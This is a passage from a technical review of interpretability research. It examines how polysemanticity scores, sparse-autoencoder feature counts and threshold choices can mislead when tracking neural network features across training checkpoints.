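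The contrast between influence and monosemanticity makes sense because the score is calculated for one neuron at a time, while the copying experiment tests 16 together. A group can gain influence over the output without any of its members becoming more selective. The score could also have missed a real improvement, since it measures selectivity only for the 100 classes. If a neuron went from responding to a mixture of textures to detecting just one, but that texture appeared in 34 classes, its score might not change.

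## What average scores reveal about feature disentanglement

A network's average polysemanticity score can fall without its features becoming more disentangled. Small examples using $P$, the number of features a neuron responds to, show why.

### How the mean can fall

In the two-neuron layer described earlier, scaled so that both directions have length 1, lipstick lies along (0.71, 0.71) and boar along (0.71, −0.71), so $P = 2$ for both neurons. If training rotates both directions by 45 degrees so that lipstick lies on the first neuron and boar on the second, $P$ falls to 1 for both. The mean halves, but the features are no easier to separate, because their directions are at right angles both before and after the rotation. The same is true with a ReLU if feature strengths lie between 0 and 1 and each neuron has a bias of 1, because neither total falls below 0 and the ReLU passes both on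 unaltered.

The mean can even fall while the features become harder to separate. Suppose lipstick moves to (1, 0) and boar to (0.95, 0.31). The first neuron then has $P = 1.95$ and the second has $P = 1$, so the mean falls from 2 to about 1.5, while the angle between the features shrinks from 90 degrees to 18. An observer can still recover both features by combining the neurons, but the calculation multiplies any noise in the activations by about three. If training reversed this change, the features would become easier to separate and the mean would rise.

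A neuron can also become monosemantic by losing information. Suppose only one neuron in a layer responds to boar, and it also responds to lipstick. If it stops responding to boar, its $P$ falls from 2 to 1, and the layer no longer represents boar.

Scoring dead neurons as 0 also lowers the mean. If 50 of 100 neurons with $P = 3$ die, the mean drops from 3 to 1.5, even though the other 50 have not changed.

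The mean can also fall because neurons become copies of one another. Suppose four neurons respond to A + B, A − B, C + D and C − D. Every neuron has $P = 2$, and an observer can recover all four features. If all four neurons then come to respond only to A, every neuron has $P = 1$, but the observer can no longer recover B, C or D. In a larger layer, copies can keep the mean low even when most features share one neuron. If nine neurons detect only lipstick and a tenth responds equally to eleven other features, the mean is 2.

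| Change | Mean $P$ | Effect on the features | Measure that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions rotate onto the neurons | 2 → 1 | Equally separable | Angles between features |
| Directions move closer together | 2 → 1.5 | Harder to separate | Angles between features |
| A neuron drops one of two features | 2 → 1 | One feature lost | Coverage of each feature |
| Half the neurons die | 3 → 1.5 | Depends on what the survivors represent | Share of dead neurons |
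| Four neurons become copies | 2 → 1 | Three of four features lost | Redundancy and coverage |

Plettscher's measure of coverage, or how fully a network represents its features, should detect lost features, but it doesn't detect when the neuron drops boar because it averages over features. The neuron first gives half a unit each to lipstick and boar, then a whole unit to lipstick and nothing to boar, so the average is 0.5 both times. It's safer to fit a linear readout for each feature on the whole layer and report each readout's performance separately. In a real network, researchers can do this only for concepts they have labelled, so an unlabelled feature could disappear unnoticed.

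Redundancy is easier to measure because it doesn't require a list of features. In the four-neuron example, if the features are independent and vary equally, the correlation between the first two neurons rises from 0 to 1. But redundancy alone doesn't show that features were lost, because a network could keep every feature and use spare neurons as backups.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

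A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as the rotation example shows. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) lists rotation as one of several other causes of polysemanticity. Another is the incidental collisions that Lecomte and colleagues produced with an L1 penalty. A third is noise, which can force a network to spread each feature over several neurons so that the feature survives if some of them fail.

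A neuron might also represent different features at different levels of activation. If it takes the value 1 for lipstick and 2 for boar, its $P$ is 1.5, yet an observer can tell the two apart from this neuron alone as long as they never appear together. Detecting such a code requires looking at the full distribution of the neuron's activations and checking that the levels don't overlap.

A network that memorises arbitrary items might, in effect, assign each one a binary number. Ten on-off neurons can give each of 1,000 items a different pattern, with each neuron firing for about 500 unrelated items. These neurons would score as extremely polysemantic on a measure based on top-activating examples. Whether the layer is in superposition depends on whether it is described as having 1,000 overlapping features or ten binary digits with a neuron each.

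Finally, the observer may mistake one feature for several. For example, a ResNet-50 neuron that seems to respond to windmills and dogs is probably a triangle detector, and no statistic calculated from the windmill and dog labels would correct that mistake.

Rotation is probably the easiest of these causes to test, because researchers can score other directions in the same layer. Bau and colleagues' test with random mixtures of AlexNet's neurons showed that features aligned with individual neurons in a fully trained network. Repeating the test at successive checkpoints would show whether this alignment changed during training.

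Principal components are another set of directions to compare with. The first principal component is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. In the lipstick-and-boar layer, if the two features occur independently and lipstick varies more, the first component is lipstick and the second is boar. Both components have $P = 1$ before and after the rotation, while the mean for the neurons falls from 2 to 1. A falling curve for neurons with a flat curve for components would therefore suggest that the features were aligning with the neurons rather than separating from each other.

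However, a poor score for the components wouldn't show that the features are entangled. If lipstick and boar vary equally, any two perpendicular directions in that layer are equally good principal components, so the choice among them is arbitrary. A layer of $n$ neurons also has at most $n$ components, all perpendicular to each other. Five features arranged in a pentagon can't all match two perpendicular components, however cleanly a network uses them.

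### Neurons that several models share

An average can also hide groups of neurons that change in different ways. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, published in June 2026, is the best example so far, although it compares models of different sizes, not stages of training. The researchers ran the same inputs through two models and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They counted a pair as shared if each neuron was the other's closest match. In language models with up to 30 billion parameters, the number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so shared neurons made up a smaller fraction of the total in larger models.

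The two groups also differed in selectivity. For Pythia, the researchers measured selectivity by the kurtosis of a neuron's effects on the vocabulary, much as Avrahamy and colleagues do. Mean kurtosis rose with model size for the shared neurons and stayed near zero for the others. For the image model OpenCLIP, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. As models grew, GPT-5.4 answered yes more often for shared neurons and less often for the rest.

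Mean selectivity can fall as models grow even if no group of neurons becomes less selective. Suppose 10% of a small model's neurons are shared and have a selectivity of 0.5, while the others have 0.1. The mean is 0.14. If the number of shared neurons grows as the total number of neurons to the power 0.68, a model with ten times as many neurons has a shared fraction of only 4.8%. If the shared neurons now have a selectivity of 0.8 and the others still have 0.1, the mean drops slightly to 0.134, even though the shared neurons have become much more selective.

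The finding may partly reflect how the researchers divided the neurons. They theorize that neurons dominated by one feature are easier to match between models, while neurons that mix features do so differently in each model. If so, the shared group is roughly the most selective few percent of neurons. As that fraction shrinks, its average selectivity would rise even if selectivity across all neurons stayed the same, just as the average height of the tallest 5% of people exceeds that of the tallest 10%. The researchers checked that untrained networks and shuffled inputs don't produce the same growth in the number of matches, but those checks don't address this problem. The OpenCLIP result suggests this isn't the full explanation, because moving moderately selective neurons out of the shared group should make the non-shared neurons look more selective, not less.

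Separating shared neurons from the rest is still useful, because the shared neurons matter more to the output. When researchers set 2,672 shared neurons in Pythia-160M to zero, the model's perplexity rose much more than when they did the same to an equal number of other neurons in the same layers. These shared neurons make up about 7% of the model's MLP neurons, so a plain mean gives them only about 7% of the weight.

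Some evidence also comes from training, where the researchers compared two runs of each of five small Pythia models at seven checkpoints. The table shows the number of shared neurons in four of the models.

| Model | MLP neurons | Step 0 | Step 1,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3,072 | 51 | 254 | 194 | 517 |
| Pythia-70M | 12,288 | 143 | 417 | 1,072 | 1,535 |
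| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 97 | 5,192 | 2,905 | 3,156 |
| Pythia-410M | 98,304 | 106 | 9,770 | 3,787 | 5,178 |

In the two largest models, the number of shared neurons peaked at step 1,000 and then fell by 44% and 61% by step 10,000. Each row comes from a single pair of runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. The researchers didn't report how selective the shared neurons were at these checkpoints. The early shared neurons might have been very selective, or they might have matched only because both runs learned the same common words first. But their number clearly changes a lot early in training, so anyone averaging a neuron score over that period should report it separately for shared and unshared neurons.

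### Counting features with entropy

Instead of scoring neurons, researchers can try to measure the features directly. Bereska and colleagues do this by training a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations. Let $z_{i,s}$ be the activation of the autoencoder's entry $i$ on sample $s$, and let $N$ be the number of neurons in the layer. They calculate

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j \sum_s |z_{j,s}|}, \qquad F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

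The effective number of features, $F$, is the exponentiated entropy used earlier for single neurons, but here the shares $p_i$ describe how a whole layer divides its activity among features. If five features are equally active in a layer of two neurons, $F = 5$ and $\psi = 5/2 = 2.5$. Bereska and colleagues interpret a $\psi$ above 1 as superposition.

This measure handles the rotation example correctly. If lipstick and boar are equally active, an autoencoder that finds both gives $F = 2$ before and after the rotation, because its entries can follow any direction. $F$ falls to 1 if the layer loses boar.

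But $F$ doesn't measure the angles between features. When lipstick and boar are only 18 degrees apart, an autoencoder that still finds both gives $F = 2$ and $\psi = 1$, the same as when they are at right angles. So $F$ could miss the overlap in Bal's under-trained networks, which had room for every feature but hadn't yet separated them. $F$ also depends on how evenly the features are active. If lipstick accounts for 90% of the activity and boar for 10%, $F$ is only 1.4, even though the layer fully represents both features.

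To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons, with sparsities from 0.001 to 0.999. They calculated reference values directly from the networks' weights, then trained autoencoders with 40 entries on the activations and computed $\psi$ from the autoencoders. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94, which is good evidence that the autoencoder preserves the ranking of networks from less to more superposition. The correlation is weaker evidence that the absolute values are right, since an estimate that was always double the true value would also correlate perfectly.

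Another experiment provides some support for the absolute values. Bereska and colleagues took transformers that reverse or sort short sequences and compressed their internal activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. For reversal, the original model had 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features. Compression raised $\psi$ from about 0.3 to 1. Beyond that point, $F$ fell along with the number of dimensions, and the model soon stopped working. So $F$ seems to correspond to a limit on compression in these tasks. Bereska and colleagues think superposition doesn't help here because the features are active on most inputs.

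Bereska and colleagues also found a case in which polysemanticity and the number of features may move in opposite directions. They cite Marshall and Kirchner, who showed that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic because the network has to store each feature in several places. But when Bereska and colleagues applied dropout to small networks that learned three simple logical tasks, $F$ fell by up to half. They suggest that the extra copies leave less room for other features. That could be right, but they didn't score the neurons in these networks for polysemanticity. Dropout also lowered accuracy, so the networks may have had fewer features because they had learned less.

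### The drop at grokking

Sometimes a network memorises its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, learns to solve new ones, which is called grokking. Bereska and colleagues studied it in a network with 48 hidden neurons that learned to add two numbers modulo 53 (keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 53). They trained it on 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs for 25,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 250 steps.

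$F$ dropped sharply when the network began to generalise. (They place this at epoch 60, but with about 1,120 training pairs and batches of 128, epoch 60 would come after only about 530 steps. They probably mean the 60th checkpoint, around step 15,000.) They suggest that the network first stored many separate associations between inputs and answers, then replaced them with a compact representation of the rule.

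If that is what happened, the number of features fell because the network no longer needed most of them. The remaining features may also have been easier to separate, but $F$ can't show this. The average $P$ across neurons might have fallen at the same time for the same reason.

$F$ had a correlation of 0.908 with the local learning coefficient, a measure of network complexity, although the coefficient declined smoothly where $F$ dropped suddenly. Bereska and colleagues give a p-value below 0.001, but both curves come from one training run with one random seed, so the evidence is much weaker than the p-value suggests.

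The autoencoder may also have contributed to the drop. Its training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of its activations. If all the network's activations halve, the first term falls to a quarter of its size but the second only halves, which has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$. A stronger penalty can suppress features, so $F$ might fall just because the network's activations became smaller. Rescaling the activations to the same average size at every checkpoint would rule this out. Repeating the experiment with several seeds and values of $\lambda$ would also help.

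### Autoencoders that follow a model through training

$F$ shows how many features there are at a checkpoint but not whether they are the same ones as before, and the features of separately trained autoencoders are hard to match. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with SAE-Track, which starts each autoencoder from the weights of the previous one. A feature at one checkpoint, such as entry 1,000, then usually has a recognisable successor at the next. In Pythia-410M, the first autoencoder trained on 300 million tokens, but each later one needed only 5 to 15 million.

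Xu and colleagues distinguish features that respond to one token, such as "century", from features that respond to a concept, such as user authentication. Many token features are present before training. Concept features form later, and some develop from entries that at first responded to a mix of unrelated tokens.

The researchers took the 25 tokens in context that most activated a feature at the final checkpoint. At every earlier checkpoint, they computed the average cosine similarity of the model's activations on those tokens and subtracted the average for randomly chosen tokens. The difference was usually high from the start for token features, while for concept features it started low, rose gradually and then levelled off.

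The high starting value for token features does not come from learning, since even a random network gives similar activations to repeated copies of the same word. The curves were also likely to end high, because the researchers chose tokens that belong together in the finished model. This selection would miss a feature that formed at step 5,000 and vanished by step 50,000. In one of the GPT-2 models, nearly all activations pointed in the same direction early in training, so the random tokens used as a baseline had a similarity close to 1, and the difference from that baseline dropped to almost zero for every feature.

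Xu and colleagues also found that a feature's direction often keeps changing after its meaning has settled, so the rotation example is more than a theoretical worry. If this also happens in MLP neurons, their scores could change even when the features' meanings don't. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers studied the residual stream, where individual coordinates have little special significance.

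In one example, a feature responded to the word "firm" in both "hold firm" and "law firm" before training, but by the end it responded only to companies. A score that counts meanings would fall from 2 to 1. That drop is a gain in separation if another feature now responds to the "hold firm" sense, and a loss if none does.

Starting each autoencoder from the previous one could create continuity, since an old feature might keep its place even when a better description was available. To check this, Xu and colleagues began with the final checkpoint and worked backwards. The overall pattern was the same, so the order alone is unlikely to have produced it, but individual features could still have been tracked incorrectly. When an entry changes meaning, the model's feature may have changed, or the autoencoder may have switched to a different feature.

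### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids matching features between autoencoders by learning a single list of features for all checkpoints at once. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* applies this method to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. If $\mathbf{a}^t(x)$ is the layer's activation vector on token $x$ at checkpoint $t$, the crosscoder computes

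$$\mathbf{f}(x) = g\Big(\sum_t E^t\,\mathbf{a}^t(x) + \mathbf{d}\Big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}}^t(x) = D^t\,\mathbf{f}(x) + \mathbf{c}^t$$

All checkpoints share the same feature activations $\mathbf{f}(x)$, but each has its own matrix $D^t$ for reconstructing its activations. Column $i$ of $D^t$ gives the direction of feature $i$ at checkpoint $t$, and its length indicates how strongly the feature is present. A penalty shrinks this length towards zero at checkpoints where the feature does not help with reconstruction.

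The researchers found two main groups of features. Some existed in the random network, weakened abruptly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. At about the same time, most features turned nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions, then rotated more slowly for the rest of training. Pythia has no public checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so the turn may have been less sudden than it looks.

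Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. This is a high share, because 11 of the checkpoints come before step 1,000. A feature that appears at step 1,000 can be present in at most 21 checkpoints, or 66%, so one that passes 60% can be missing from at most one of those 21. By contrast, Wilam's sets of Python neurons never stabilized. The two results come from different models and methods, but both could be true if features persist while the neurons that carry them change. An individual neuron's score would then be a poor guide to the history of any feature.

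More complex features tended to reach full strength later. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of peak strength. This fits the idea that complex features might explain the falling MIS in image networks, but complexity accounts for only about 10% of the variation in peak time. Features with a known function gave clearer examples. Those that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

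*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares two or three Pythia checkpoints at a time and describes features that first detect a single token and later respond to a group of tokens, such as nouns formed from verbs. Some of this change happened after the model's accuracy had stopped improving. A neuron that changed this way would, like the "casa" neuron, get a higher score if each token counted as a feature.

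The shared activations are also the crosscoder's main limitation. Since $\mathbf{f}(x)$ is the same for all checkpoints, a feature can grow, fade or rotate, but it can't respond to different tokens at different checkpoints. If a model's feature gradually broadens from "payment" to all nouns formed from verbs, the crosscoder can only represent this as one feature fading while another grows. The penalty also favours features used by many checkpoints, which probably makes them look somewhat more persistent than they are. *Crosscoding Through Time* reports that crosscoders have more dead entries and slightly larger errors when the checkpoints are further apart in training, so changes over long intervals are harder to measure reliably.

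None of these studies both measured the angles between features at each checkpoint and scored the MLP neurons. A crosscoder's feature directions would make those angles easy to measure. For each checkpoint, one could compute how much each feature overlaps with the others active at the same time, then compare the average overlap with the average neuron score. If the neuron score often fell when the overlap did not, a falling score would be weak evidence of disentanglement.

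### The autoencoder's own errors

Using an autoencoder to check a neuron score helps only if the autoencoder finds the features that the network uses. Bereska and colleagues describe several ways it can fail. It may split one feature into several entries, which raises $F$, or merge several features into one entry, which lowers $F$. It may also miss a feature or contain entries unrelated to the network's computation.

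The size of the autoencoder and the strength of its penalty affect how often this happens. Bereska and colleagues varied both settings for networks with 64 hidden neurons trained on their logical tasks. With $\lambda = 0.01$, $F$ kept growing as they enlarged the autoencoder. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 or more, $F$ levelled off, but at 10 the penalty suppressed the features entirely. The plateau is reassuring, but it doesn't show that $F$ levelled off at the correct value.

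Their results for Pythia-70M show how uncertain the absolute values of $F$ are. For one MLP layer, they give $F$ as 5,600 in one place and 10,000 in another, where they say it is 20 times the number of neurons. That ratio counts the 512 coordinates of the layer's output as neurons, but the layer has 2,048 hidden neurons, which would make the ratio about 5. They recommend using $F$ only to compare networks analysed in the same way.

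Even fair comparisons depend on the assumption that each feature is a single direction. Researchers have found exceptions, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. An autoencoder with one entry per direction may need several entries to describe the circle, and the number may change during training as the circle forms.

Autoencoders are trained to produce sparse descriptions, so sparse features in their output aren't independent evidence that the network separates its features. Autoencoders find token features even in untrained networks. A useful comparison would therefore report the result at step 0, use several seeds and at least two autoencoder sizes at every checkpoint, and show how much of the model's performance survives when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations. If that share rises during training, the autoencoder is describing later checkpoints better,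 which may account for some of the apparent change in the features.

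## How thresholds, example counts and datasets change the result

Researchers who score neurons at successive checkpoints must choose thresholds, numbers of examples, embedding models and a probe dataset. Any of these choices can turn a flat polysemanticity curve into a rising or falling one, even for the same checkpoints.

### Fixed, relative and percentile thresholds

If the neuron that responds to four features with strengths 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 doubles all four responses by the next checkpoint, the number of responses above 0.5 rises from 1 to 3. $P$ stays at 2.0, exponentiated entropy at 3.4 and the class selectivity index at 0.5, because these scores depend only on the ratios between responses.

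If training doubles a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halves its outgoing weights, the network computes the same function as before. But with a fixed activation threshold, a neuron previously counted as monosemantic may now be counted as responding to three features. If activations grow throughout a layer during training, the average count will tend to rise regardless of how the features change.

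A relative threshold avoids this problem. The neuron has one response above half of its own largest response, both before and after the doubling. But this count can rise when the neuron gains nothing. If the strongest response weakens from 1.0 to 0.7, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.35 and the count goes from 1 to 3. ($P$ also rises, from 2.0 to 2.4, so whether this neuron has become more polysemantic is partly a matter of definition.)

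A percentile threshold selects a fixed share of the neurons for each feature, such as the top quarter. The average number of sets each neuron belongs to then can't change, as with the fixed-size sets of expert neurons in multilingual models. With four features and the top quarter selected, that average is always one. The table assumes that every neuron in a layer has the same four strengths, but for different features.

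| Change in every neuron | Responses above 0.5 | Responses above half the largest | Average number of top-quarter sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses double | 1 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| The strongest response falls to 0.7 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 1 → 1 |
| The three weaker responses rise to 0.6 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 1 |

In the last row every neuron really does respond more broadly, and the percentile method misses it.

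The direction of a trend can also depend on the threshold. In the earlier example where the responses changed to 1.0, 0.9, 0.25 and 0.25, the count above 0.3 fell, but the count above 0.5 rose from 1 to 2.

Ait Hou and Hwa called a neuron sense-selective if its average responses to two senses of a word differed by more than twice its typical spread. Fewer than 1% of GPT-2's neurons in any layer met this threshold. Lowering it from 2 to 1.5 roughly doubled the share, which stayed below 2%, so their conclusion that such neurons are rare holds at both thresholds. A claim about change over training would depend more on the threshold. If every neuron's difference grew by a third relative to its spread, those between 1.5 and 2 would cross the threshold of 2, and the number of sense-selective neurons would roughly double.

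### Overlap between sets of active neurons

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, used a percentile threshold to measure polysemanticity in language models. For each class in a dataset, they selected the 30% of neurons with the highest average absolute activation, and they called a neuron polysemantic if they had selected it for more than one class. Their neurons are coordinates of a layer's hidden state, not hidden units of the MLP blocks. In GPT-2, the sets for positive and negative film reviews from the IMDB dataset overlapped by more than 60%, which they describe as a high degree of polysemanticity.

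Some overlap would occur by chance. Two random sets that each contain 30% of the neurons overlap on average by 30% if overlap means the share of one set that also belongs to the other, or by about 18% if it means the number of shared neurons divided by the number in at least one of the sets.

Neurons that are active on almost any text are a bigger problem. The ranking uses the size of a neuron's activation, not how much the activation differs between classes, so a generally active neuron gets into both sets. Suppose one neuron in six is highly active on all English text, and the rest of each set is random. The overlap is then 63%, even though no neuron responds to whether a review is positive.

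Shuffling the labels would give a very different baseline, with an overlap close to 100%. Each shuffled class would contain a random mixture of positive and negative reviews, so the neurons' average activations would be nearly the same for both classes. An overlap somewhat above 60% would be well above the level for unrelated sets and well below the level for shuffled labels, so it's hard to call it high or low without saying which comparison matters.

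When there are only two classes, ranking neurons by the difference in their activity between classes can give an overlap of 0% or 100% for the same neurons, depending on whether the ranking uses the sign of the difference. If the researchers selected the neurons that were most active on positive reviews relative to negative ones, and then did the reverse, the two sets would have no neurons in common. If they ignored the sign, the sets would be identical.

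Haider and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold of 5% on AG-News, which has four classes of news. Neurons 480 and 675 were in the sets for all four classes. If the sets were random and independent, a given neuron would be in all four about once in 160,000 times, so chance isn't a good explanation. But neuron 675 had almost the same distribution of activations for every class, which suggests it is generally active. Neuron 480's distributions were partly separate, so it may carry some information about the topic.

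If a few neurons become highly active on all inputs during training, this kind of overlap will rise even if no neuron comes to represent another class. A checkpoint study should therefore report how much of the overlap comes from neurons in every set.

### The number of examples and clusters

Scores based on top-activating examples need enough examples to reveal a neuron's less common features, but too many can make a monosemantic neuron look polysemantic. Suppose a neuron detects only boars and the probe dataset contains ten pictures of them. The top ten images are all boars, but the top 50 include 40 images that barely activate the neuron. If two boars have a similarity of 1 and any other pair has 0.2, clarity (the average similarity across all pairs) is 1 for the top ten images and 0.23 for the top 50.

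The size of the probe dataset matters for the same reason. The 200 most activating images are the top 0.02% of a million images, but the top 0.4% of 50,000. Someone who used a small probe dataset for some checkpoints and a large one for others would be comparing different parts of the neurons' responses.

A small set of top examples can also make a broad unit look narrow. Ait Hou and Hwa describe an entry in a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder whose automatically generated label is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". The entry is active on 47.5% of their inputs, and for 232 ambiguous words it responds about equally to both senses. The label may fit the strongest examples, but it doesn't describe what the entry does most of the time.

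After collecting examples, researchers may have to choose how many clusters to group them into. The SemanticLens polysemanticity score always uses two, so it doesn't show how many features a neuron has, and it can even fall as the neuron gains features.

| Features, equally common | Clarity | Two-cluster polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.57 to 0.67 |

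If a neuron responds to six features, each of the two clusters contains a mixture of them, and two mixtures resemble each other more than two pure clusters do, though the exact score depends on how the algorithm divides the features. A neuron that went from two features to six would therefore seem to become less polysemantic. Clarity changes in the right direction here, which is a good reason to report both scores. Both fell in the ResNet50 that Dreyer and colleagues trained on part of ImageNet, so its neurons could have gained features, though these scores can't establish that.

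Letting an algorithm choose the number of clusters helps, but the algorithm still has settings, such as the smallest group that counts as a cluster. If this minimum is five images, a feature with only four images in the gallery does not get its own cluster.

### An index calibrated against chance

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* combines three measures into a polysemanticity index and compares each measure with a null baseline. The researchers applied the index to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using images from Tiny ImageNet. For each neuron, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most, converted them into embeddings with CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space, and then computed the three measures.

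1. **Separation, $S$.** They divided the patches into two, three, four or five clusters. If $a$ is a patch's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. $S$ is the average silhouette for the best number of clusters, or 0 if no division gives a positive average.
2. **Agreement with classes, $Q$.** This is the normalised mutual information between the clusters and the images' class labels. It is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are statistically independent.
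3. **Ease of naming, $D$.** For each cluster's average embedding, they found the two best-matching text descriptions and subtracted the second similarity from the first. $D$ is the average of these differences.

To calibrate a score $X$, they computed it on 20 randomised versions of the data, with mean $\mu_X$ and standard deviation $\sigma_X$. The index is the product of the calibrated scores:

$$\hat{X} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(X-\mu_X)/\sigma_X}}, \qquad \text{PSI} = \hat{S}\,\hat{Q}\,\hat{D}$$

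A score at chance level becomes 0.5, so a neuron at chance on all three has an index of 0.125. The maximum is 1.

The calibration of $Q$ shows why a null baseline is useful. If all 50 patches come from different classes, the clusters can't meaningfully reflect the classes, but the formula for $Q$ still gives 0.30 with two equal clusters. Shuffling the cluster labels also gives 0.30, so the calibrated score is correctly 0.5.

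The null baseline for $S$ doesn't work as described. The researchers say they rotated all the embeddings together, but rotation doesn't change the distances between them, so the silhouettes should be the same before and after, apart from random variation in the clustering algorithm. $\hat{S}$ should then be about 0.5 for every neuron. But in the published results, $\hat{S}$ separates real neurons from the null baseline perfectly in the last group of layers. The calculation must have differed from the description, so it isn't clear what a high $\hat{S}$ means.

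The researchers report this separation as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real neuron scores higher than a randomly chosen null one. They tested the last two of ResNet-50's four groups of layers, layer3 and layer4.

| Score | AUROC, layer3 | AUROC, layer4 |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat{S}$ | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| $\hat{Q}$ | 0.890 | 0.934 |
| $\hat{D}$ | 0.820 | 0.874 |
| Full index | 0.940 | 0.987 |

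These high values show only that real neurons differ from random data, and monosemantic neurons differ from it too. A more relevant test would measure how well the index distinguishes neurons that people judge polysemantic from those they judge monosemantic.

$D$ is also a doubtful measure of whether the clusters have different meanings, because its formula doesn't compare the clusters with each other. If both clusters clearly showed lipsticks, $D$ could still be high. The 1,602 descriptions combine 267 names with six sentence templates. If the two best matches can be the same name in different templates, the difference between them may be tiny even for a cluster with an obvious name.

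The researchers tested whether the clusters affect a neuron's activation by replacing image patches for ten high-scoring neurons. Inserting another patch from the same cluster raised the neuron's activation by 0.15 on average, while inserting a patch from the neuron's other cluster lowered it significantly. That drop is odd if the neurons respond strongly to both clusters. The surrounding image may also affect activation, or the second cluster may be a weaker feature than the gallery suggests.

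The index's rankings of neurons are sensitive to the number of patches. Rankings based on 10 patches correlated at about 0.21 with those based on 50. With 40 patches, the correlation was still only about 0.42, although the 40 most activating patches are all among the top 50. These correlations are too low to support the researchers' description of the rankings as robust to reasonable changes.

They also recalculated $D$ for 200 neurons with a different CLIP text encoder. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.21, so which neurons seem easy to name depends heavily on the model used to name them. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

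An average over 2,048 neurons could still be fairly stable, since much of the noise in individual scores would cancel, but following individual neurons with this index would be much harder. The index also measures confidence that a raw score is above chance more than how far above chance it is. A calibrated score is 0.95 when the raw score is 3 standard deviations above chance and 0.998 at 6, so neurons already far from chance can change a lot with little effect on the index.

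### The geometry of the embedding

Embedding models differ in how similar they make unrelated images look. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that the average similarity between pairs of images was 0.07 in DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP. When they scored sparse autoencoder entries by the similarity of the images that activated them, CLIP embeddings gave the highest scores and DINOv3 embeddings the lowest, whichever model the autoencoder came from.

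A clarity of 0.60 therefore means different things in different embeddings. One way to adjust for this is to subtract the average similarity of random pairs and divide by one minus that average, which gives $(0.60 - 0.07)/(1 - 0.07) = 0.57$ in DINOv3 but 0.17 in CLIP. A fixed external model has the same bias at every checkpoint, but the bias can change when the embedding comes from the network being trained. For example, a raw similarity score would have started near its maximum in the GPT-2 model whose early activations nearly all pointed the same way.

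Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no external embedding. They treat an autoencoder entry as active on an image if its activation is above its average on the training data. Let $B_n$ be the set of entries active on image $n$. The score of entry $k$ is the average, over pairs of images $i$ and $j$ that both activate it, of

$$\frac{|B_i \cap B_j|}{|B_i \cup B_j|}$$

An entry scores high if the images that activate it also share many other active entries. For example, an entry for birds' wings should often be active along with entries for beaks and feathers. Entries that are never active score 0, and the published averages exclude them.

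If all of an entry's activations double, the threshold doubles too, so the score passes the doubling test. But the score also depends on how many entries are active at once. Any two images that activate entry $k$ share at least that entry, so if each image has 10 active entries, the score can't be lower than $1/19$, or 0.053. With 64 active entries, the minimum is $1/127$, or 0.008. Scores from autoencoders with different limits on the number of active entries are therefore not directly comparable.

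The researchers tracked the score over 25 epochs of autoencoder training. The image models stayed fixed, so any change came from the autoencoders. For DINOv3, the average rose at first, then fell and levelled off. For BLIP2, it fell without an initial rise. In one type of autoencoder, allowing only 10 active entries per image gave much higher scores throughout training than allowing 32 or 64. This may partly reflect the higher minimum. In another type, which applies the limit to a whole batch instead of each image, the scores were lower and the size of the limit made less difference.

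An autoencoder's score can change while the network stays the same, which can mislead comparisons between a network's checkpoints. If each autoencoder starts from the previous one, as in SAE-Track, the later ones have had more training, which could produce a trend by itself. Training separate autoencoders from scratch at a few checkpoints, all for the same number of steps, would help to distinguish the effect of this extra training from changes in the network.

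### What the probe dataset contains

Dataset labels determine which differences a class-based score can detect. Suppose a probe dataset has 1,000 classes, 120 of which are dog breeds, and a neuron responds equally to all dogs and to nothing else. Its class selectivity index is 0.79, or 1 if the researchers merge the breeds into a single class. If training then narrows the neuron's response to beagles, the index rises to 1 with the breed labels but doesn't change with the merged label.

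Coarse labels can also hide polysemanticity. If a lipstick neuron starts to respond to nail varnish too, a single "cosmetics" class will not show the change. Labels that are too detailed for one neuron may be too coarse for another, so no single set of classes solves the problem. A neuron that responds to a texture shared by many classes, as in the topographic training study, looks unselective at either level of detail.

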